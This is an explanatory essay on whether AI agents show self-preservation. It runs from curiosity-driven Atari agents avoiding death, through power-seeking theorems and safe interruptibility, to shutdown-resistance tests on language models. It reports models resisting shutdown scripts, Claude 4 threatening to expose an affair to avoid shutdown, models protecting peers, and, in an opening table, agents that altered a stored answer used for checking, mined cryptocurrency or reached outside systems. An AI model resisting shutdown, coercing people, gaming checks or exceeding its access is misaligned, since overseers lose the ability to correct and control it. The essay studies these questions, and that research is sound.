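| FunSearch | Searched for programs with high scores on a mathematical problem | Altered the stored answer used for checking | No rule reported | The aim of the project, but selection was by score |
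| ROME | Trained to complete tasks with software tools | Computing power for mining cryptocurrency; an outside connection | It set off security alarms; no instruction to the agent reported | None reported |
| OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack | Prompted to complete a test of hacking skills | Contact with one another; access to an outside company's systems | They should have been isolated | None evident; METR points to interest in the scoring program |

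## Whether avoiding death in a game is self-preservation

Avoiding death in a game counts as self-preservation if an agent does it to keep itself operating because continued operation serves its aims. This definition does not require the agent to fear death or want to live. A curious agent that jumps over a skull prolongs its current game, but if the program starts a new game whenever it loses, the agent does not need to make the jump to keep operating.

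### Survival as a means to other goals

The case for calling this behaviour self-preservation rests on an argument that Stephen Omohundro made in 2008. An agent can rarely achieve anything once it has stopped operating, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep operating. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the steps before criticising them: survival would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, so agents with those goals will probably pursue survival, and will therefore probably avoid shutdown.

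A curious agent that avoids death in a game looks like a small example of self-preservation. Its only reward is novelty, and it finds less of it after dying because it has to walk back through familiar rooms.

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, at first paid little attention to the agents' avoidance of death. One who reviewed the large-scale study in 2018 was more interested in why random features worked so well and in the limits of curiosity. The reviewer noted that people had designed these games to lead a player onwards, whereas a house-cleaning robot would meet many surprises unrelated to cleaning. The reviewer mentioned the *Pong* rallies that crashed the emulator, but not the claim that the agents avoid dying. In a comment on a different paper, published alongside the review, the same reviewer asked for experiments on whether ordinary learning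 algorithms become cautious when a task is long and some actions are disastrous, even though the curious agents already provided partial evidence on that question. A comment on random network distillation later that year praised the method as simple and flexible, but also did not mention survival.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives Atari as an example of instrumental convergence, because avoiding virtual death helps an agent both to finish the game and to satisfy its curiosity. It cites the large-scale study for this example. Its main result restates Omohundro's argument in terms of how many reward functions make seeking power optimal.

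Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the counting with a simplified *Pac-Man*. Either a ghost kills the player immediately, or the player survives and reaches a cherry or an apple. If an agent values one of these three outcomes at 10, another at 5 and the third at 0, there are six ways to assign the values. Death is the best outcome in two of them, and one of the fruits is best in the other four. If there were a thousand final outcomes besides death, each with a different value, death would be best in only one of every 1,001 assignments.

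In rough terms, the general result applies when death is a state the agent can never leave and there are other states in which it could remain for good. If the values of any reward that depends only on the state of the world are swapped among the states in every possible way, then avoiding death is at least as good as dying for at least half of the resulting rewards. The proof assumes a world with finitely many states, a fixed reward, and an agent that sees the full state and acts optimally to maximise its average reward over the long run, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1.

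Turner and Tadepalli no longer require optimal behaviour, only a training process that is *retargetable*, meaning that a change in the reward can redirect the agent from one kind of outcome to another. One of their examples is *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward for the items the agent holds at the end. An agent that values the key above the sword may stay in the first room, where the key is, but one that values the sword more has to leave. Retargeting works here only if the algorithm can find its way out of that room. DQN, an older algorithm, never leaves it whatever the reward, so it is not retargetable here. Turner and Tadepalli expect the tendency to strengthen as algorithms improve.

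A curiosity bonus does something like this retargeting by itself. The hallway loses its bonus, the next room becomes the most rewarding place, and then that room loses its bonus too. Staying alive helps the agent reach each in turn. A curious agent is therefore a rather good illustration of Omohundro's informal argument.

### Why the theorem does not settle the matter

The theorem itself fits the curious agents much less well, partly because death works differently for them. Turner and colleagues treat "game over" in *Pac-Man* as a permanent state. In the study they cite for curiosity, Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal, so death returned the agent to the first room. If the agent can reach every other room from there and cares only about its long-run average reward, it loses nothing by restarting.

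With discounting, a restart lowers the agent's return, but the loss is limited by how long the agent takes to get back to where it was. A permanent death can eliminate the whole return.

An episodic return is closer to the theorem's setting, since nothing after death counts. But the theorem is hardly needed there, because any bonus that is never negative already rewards survival, as the earlier formula for the return lost by dying showed.

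The next difficulty is that a curiosity bonus depends on the agent's history. The same room gives a smaller bonus as it becomes familiar, so the reward is not a fixed function of the room. Counting the agent's memory as part of the state solves this, because the same room with the same visit counts always gives the same bonus.

But the repair creates a new problem. The theorem compares places where an agent could settle for good, yet the counts only rise, so the agent never returns to exactly the same state. If the counts stop at a ceiling to keep the number of states finite, an agent that keeps exploring eventually reaches that ceiling everywhere, and then no room is worth more than any other. The theorem concerns the long run, where a purely curiosity-driven agent in a fixed game would have no reason to avoid a restart.

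Letting rewards depend on the history can even remove the tendency to favour survival. Suppose a game has ten steps and two buttons, and the first press decides whether the agent lives. If it lives, the other nine presses can produce up to 2⁹ = 512 different sequences of screens. If it dies, it sees only one. A reward that depends only on what the agent sees therefore has many more ways to favour survival. But a reward that also depends on the presses can distinguish 512 sequences after death too, even though those presses do nothing, so the advantage of survival disappears. Curiosity bonuses depend mainly on what the agent has observed, so they are closer to the first kind. They are also a very particular choice among such rewards, and a claim about most rewards doesn't show whether any particular one favours survival.

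Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that many real tasks hide part of the state. Both cautions apply to an Atari agent that sees only the last few frames. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems of this type face five challenges. For the curious agents, calculating their returns provides better support, because it shows directly when death reduces those returns.

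### Habit, means or wish

Sceptics can point out that the agents learned by dying many times, as PPO gradually made fatal actions rarer. To learn this way, an agent only has to connect the position of a skull with the press of a button. It doesn't need to represent itself, the computer it runs on or the people who operate it.

Turner and Tadepalli add in a footnote that reward changes a network during training, but the trained network does not necessarily pursue reward. An agent might keep jumping over skulls long after survival no longer brings any reward. The jump would then be a habit rather than a means to one of the agent's goals, so it would be wrong to call it "instrumental".

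Another objection is that an agent should stop avoiding death once a restart becomes interesting. If the game generates a new level after each death, a non-episodic agent that has explored the current level gains by dying. It may seem absurd to credit an agent with self-preservation if it would die just to see a new level.

This counts against a wish to live but not against instrumental self-preservation, because instrumental value depends on circumstances. A car kept only for driving to work is useful until its owner retires. Thorstad describes a theorem by Elliott Thornley (2024) in which the same reversal appears. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what follows a press. A curious agent could switch from the first preference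 to the second once it has run out of rooms to explore.

A more serious objection is that the agent preserves only its place in the game, since its network keeps running and learning after a game over. Similarly, a person who plays carefully to avoid repeating the first level isn't acting from self-preservation, even though they avoid dying entirely as a means to an end. An episodic return makes the resemblance to self-preservation closer because it counts no rewards after the game ends, but the agent still continues afterwards.

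One of Thorstad's criticisms of Omohundro's argument is that an agent may not pursue survival even when it helps with one of its goals, because other goals, such as respecting what people want, could outweigh it. This criticism is weaker for a purely curiosity-driven agent, which has only one reward and nothing to weigh against it, as long as the agent can tell what would end its supply of novelty. Atari agents can tell that skulls would end it, but they have never encountered an operator who could shut them down.

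### Interruption by an operator

A game over is part of the game's rules, whereas an interruption comes from outside, when an operator stops an agent or temporarily takes over its controls. Orseau and Armstrong studied interruptions in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test worlds, describes the problem as designing agents that neither seek nor avoid interruptions. If shutdown means a return of 0, an agent that expects positive rewards gains by preventing it, and an agent that expects negative rewards gains by switching itself off. Episodic returns create the same survival and termination bias in games, where an enemy rather than an operator ends the episode.

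Orseau and Armstrong propose that the operator override the agent's actions instead of freezing it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) summarises their definition of safe interruptibility. A separate *interruption policy* takes control with a certain probability, which has to leave the agent enough freedom to learn but rises towards 1 in the long run so that the agent ends up responding to interruptions. The agent is *safely interruptible* if it still learns the policy that would be best if nobody interrupted it.

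Whether an agent learns to avoid interruption depends on its learning algorithm. Suppose that a corridor leads to a reward of 10 and a detour leads to a reward of 6. Half the time, an operator turns the agent back in the corridor, and it gets nothing. *Q-learning* estimates the value of a situation from the best action available there, regardless of what happened next, so it still values the corridor at 10. *Sarsa* uses the actions that actually followed, including the operator's, so it values the corridor at 5, and the agent learns to take the detour, away from the operator.

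Q-learning is safely interruptible, given enough exploration. Sarsa is not, and neither are *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. A simple modification sometimes makes these algorithms safely interruptible. The agents in the large-scale study were trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method, so they would probably have learned to avoid interruptions if anyone had interrupted them during training.

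The incentive could be as strong as the one to avoid a game over. In the worked example with γ = 0.99, a death 100 steps from the start reduces the agent's discounted reward by 28.5. If an operator instead holds the agent in a familiar place for 100 steps and then lets it continue exploring, the loss is the same. The agent does not need to understand that one is a hazard in a game and the other a person's decision to have an incentive to avoid both.

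Changing to Q-learning might not be enough for a curious agent, because Q-learning's guarantee assumes a reward that doesn't change with what the agent has visited. If an operator keeps turning the agent back at one door, the room behind it stays unfamiliar and its novelty bonus stays high while the bonuses elsewhere fade. The interruptions would make that room relatively more attractive. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

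### Shutdown tests on language models

To resist shutdown, an agent has to connect a message, a script or a person with being switched off. Language models can do this because they can read the message. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some OpenAI models avoided shutdown, and Jack Clark summed up the finding in his newsletter Import AI (2025) as "Increasingly smart systems really want to preserve themselves".

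Thorstad describes the fuller version of the tests, which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade published in 2026. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and each model ran a command to get the next problem. Partway through, the model received a notice that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

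Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4.

DeepMind's interpretability team offered a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. The models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, and nobody had made clear which took priority. The team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions. The table compares Gemini's results with those for Grok 4, the model most resistant to shutdown in Palisade's tests.

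| Instruction about shutdown | Grok 4: resisted | Gemini 2.5 Pro: did not comply at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88–95% (range for the three most capable models) | 93% |
| Allow it | 72% | 16% |
| Allow it even if it interrupts the task | 67% | – |
| It takes priority over every other instruction | 2% | 0% |

The two columns measure different things. DeepMind's team counted any action other than immediately running the command as noncompliance, even if the model tried to hand in its answers early or merely looked at the files. The wording also differed, and DeepMind's final version also told the model how to comply, by continuing to ask for the next problem. With that version, o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs.

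The same team ran two further tests relevant to self-preservation. In the first, the researchers told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, and the models still complied every time. In the second, the researchers reused the unclear instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers, and the models again complied in every run. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted in both tests. In the second test, the model had already finished its problems, so it lost nothing by stopping, like a curious agent that has fully explored its game.

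Palisade's researchers do not dispute this. They say they never claimed that the models had a general motive to survive, and they attribute most of the resistance to a drive to complete the task. They point out that one of the models they tested still showed some resistance when instructed to give shutdown absolute priority. They also warn that there are so many possible prompts that finding one that removes a behaviour is not surprising.

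Alignment researchers still disagree about whether a drive to complete tasks is reassuring. Some think it is, because people can then state their priorities in the prompt and expect the model to follow them, whereas a model that carried its own goal from one conversation to the next would be much harder to control. Others reply that Omohundro's argument never required a lasting wish to survive. A model only needs to work out, in each new task, that shutdown would prevent it from finishing. They also expect longer and harder training tasks to strengthen such reasoning, and doubt that anyone could write an instruction against every harmful shortcut in advance. The experiments so far support the first group about this one test, but they can't settle a disagreement about future models.

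Thorstad adds that the maths test involved no serious harm, and that one of the thirteen models accounts for most of the resistance that remained after a clear instruction. He also discusses a more alarming Anthropic experiment from 2025, in which Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Making that threat required a model of another person's fears, which is far beyond anything an Atari agent learns.

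Some models have also protected other models. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study of this "peer preservation", which became more common when a model had information that other models were present in the scenario. The researchers suggest "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" as one explanation. Another possibility is that the models are reproducing patterns from human writing. Neither explanation depends on the model's own survival, so a refusal to let a system be switched off is not always self-preservation. These explanations also do not apply to the curious agents, which learned from game screens rather than human writing.

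### An experiment to separate the readings

No study so far has tested a purely curiosity-driven agent in an environment with an off switch. Such an experiment could combine the curiosity bonuses from the *Atari* work with a small world from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, in which the agent can step on a button that disables an interruption.

The agent should have a non-episodic return, so that a cut-off return can't explain its caution. It should also have a world model it can plan with, as Plan2Explore does. An agent trained with PPO alone can't foresee what an unfamiliar switch will do, so ignoring the switch would show only that it didn't know what the switch did.

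1. **Vary the restart.** Train the agents with a fixed, familiar opening. Then have death lead to a new level for half of them, after showing the agents through recordings or a signal on the screen that this will happen. Count deaths per thousand steps, first with learning switched off and then with learning on.
2. **Add an off switch.** Let each agent watch the switch stop another character for good, without experiencing it itself. Then place it where the switch threatens the agent, with a button nearby that disables it.
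3. **Change what is left to explore.** Run the test once with unexplored rooms ahead and once with the whole level familiar.

The test needs a second button that does nothing, because curious agents tend to try new objects and may press the disabling button simply because they have never pressed it before. Agents would show avoidance only if they pressed the disabling button less often than the useless one. If they pressed one button in 10 per cent of runs and the other in 20 per cent, detecting the difference reliably would take about 200 runs with each button. Those runs should come from several separately trained agents, since many runs of one agent show only that agent's habits.

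| Situation | Habit | Survival as a means to novelty | Survival valued for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death leads to a new level, learning off | Still avoids death | Stops avoiding it once the old level is dull | Still avoids death |
| Death leads to a new level, learning on | Gradually stops avoiding it | Stops, or seeks death | Still avoids death |
| Unfamiliar off switch, new rooms ahead | No special reaction | Disables the switch | Disables the switch |
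| Unfamiliar off switch, everything familiar | No special reaction | Leaves the switch alone | Disables the switch |

Temporary interruptions would allow a finer test of the instrumental reading, which predicts how much effort the agent should make to avoid them. Suppose an operator stops the agent for 100 steps in half of its attempts to enter new territory, and reaching the disabling button takes 20 extra steps through familiar rooms. With the bonuses from the worked example and γ = 0.99, ignoring the button is worth about 36 and making the detour about 42, so the agent should make the detour. Once everything is familiar, both choices are worth 5, so the agent should stop making the detour.

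Thorstad's paper also describes a way to score such behaviour. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between short and long runs, and measured their success by the entropy of the run lengths. If a button makes the run longer, an agent that presses it half the time scores 1 bit, and one that always presses it scores 0. Their agents scored close to the maximum while collecting nearly as many coins as they could in the time they had. Thorstad objects that such an agent tends to collect fewer coins than an ordinary one, because it extends the run only some of the time. For a curious agent, the score would have to be reported with which run length the agent prefers, since an agent that always ends its run early also scores 0.

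The unfamiliar switch would also test two opposing views about how agents behave in situations their training did not cover. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár argued in 2023 that if training leaves open which reward an agent has learned for such situations, the agent would stay on under most of the possible rewards. With one way to shut down and nine places to remain, it would choose shutdown under only about one in ten. Thorstad replies that the possible rewards are not equally likely, because agents generalise from similar situations they have met. Neither side discusses the possibility that a curious agent may throw the switch to see what happens, because the switch is new.
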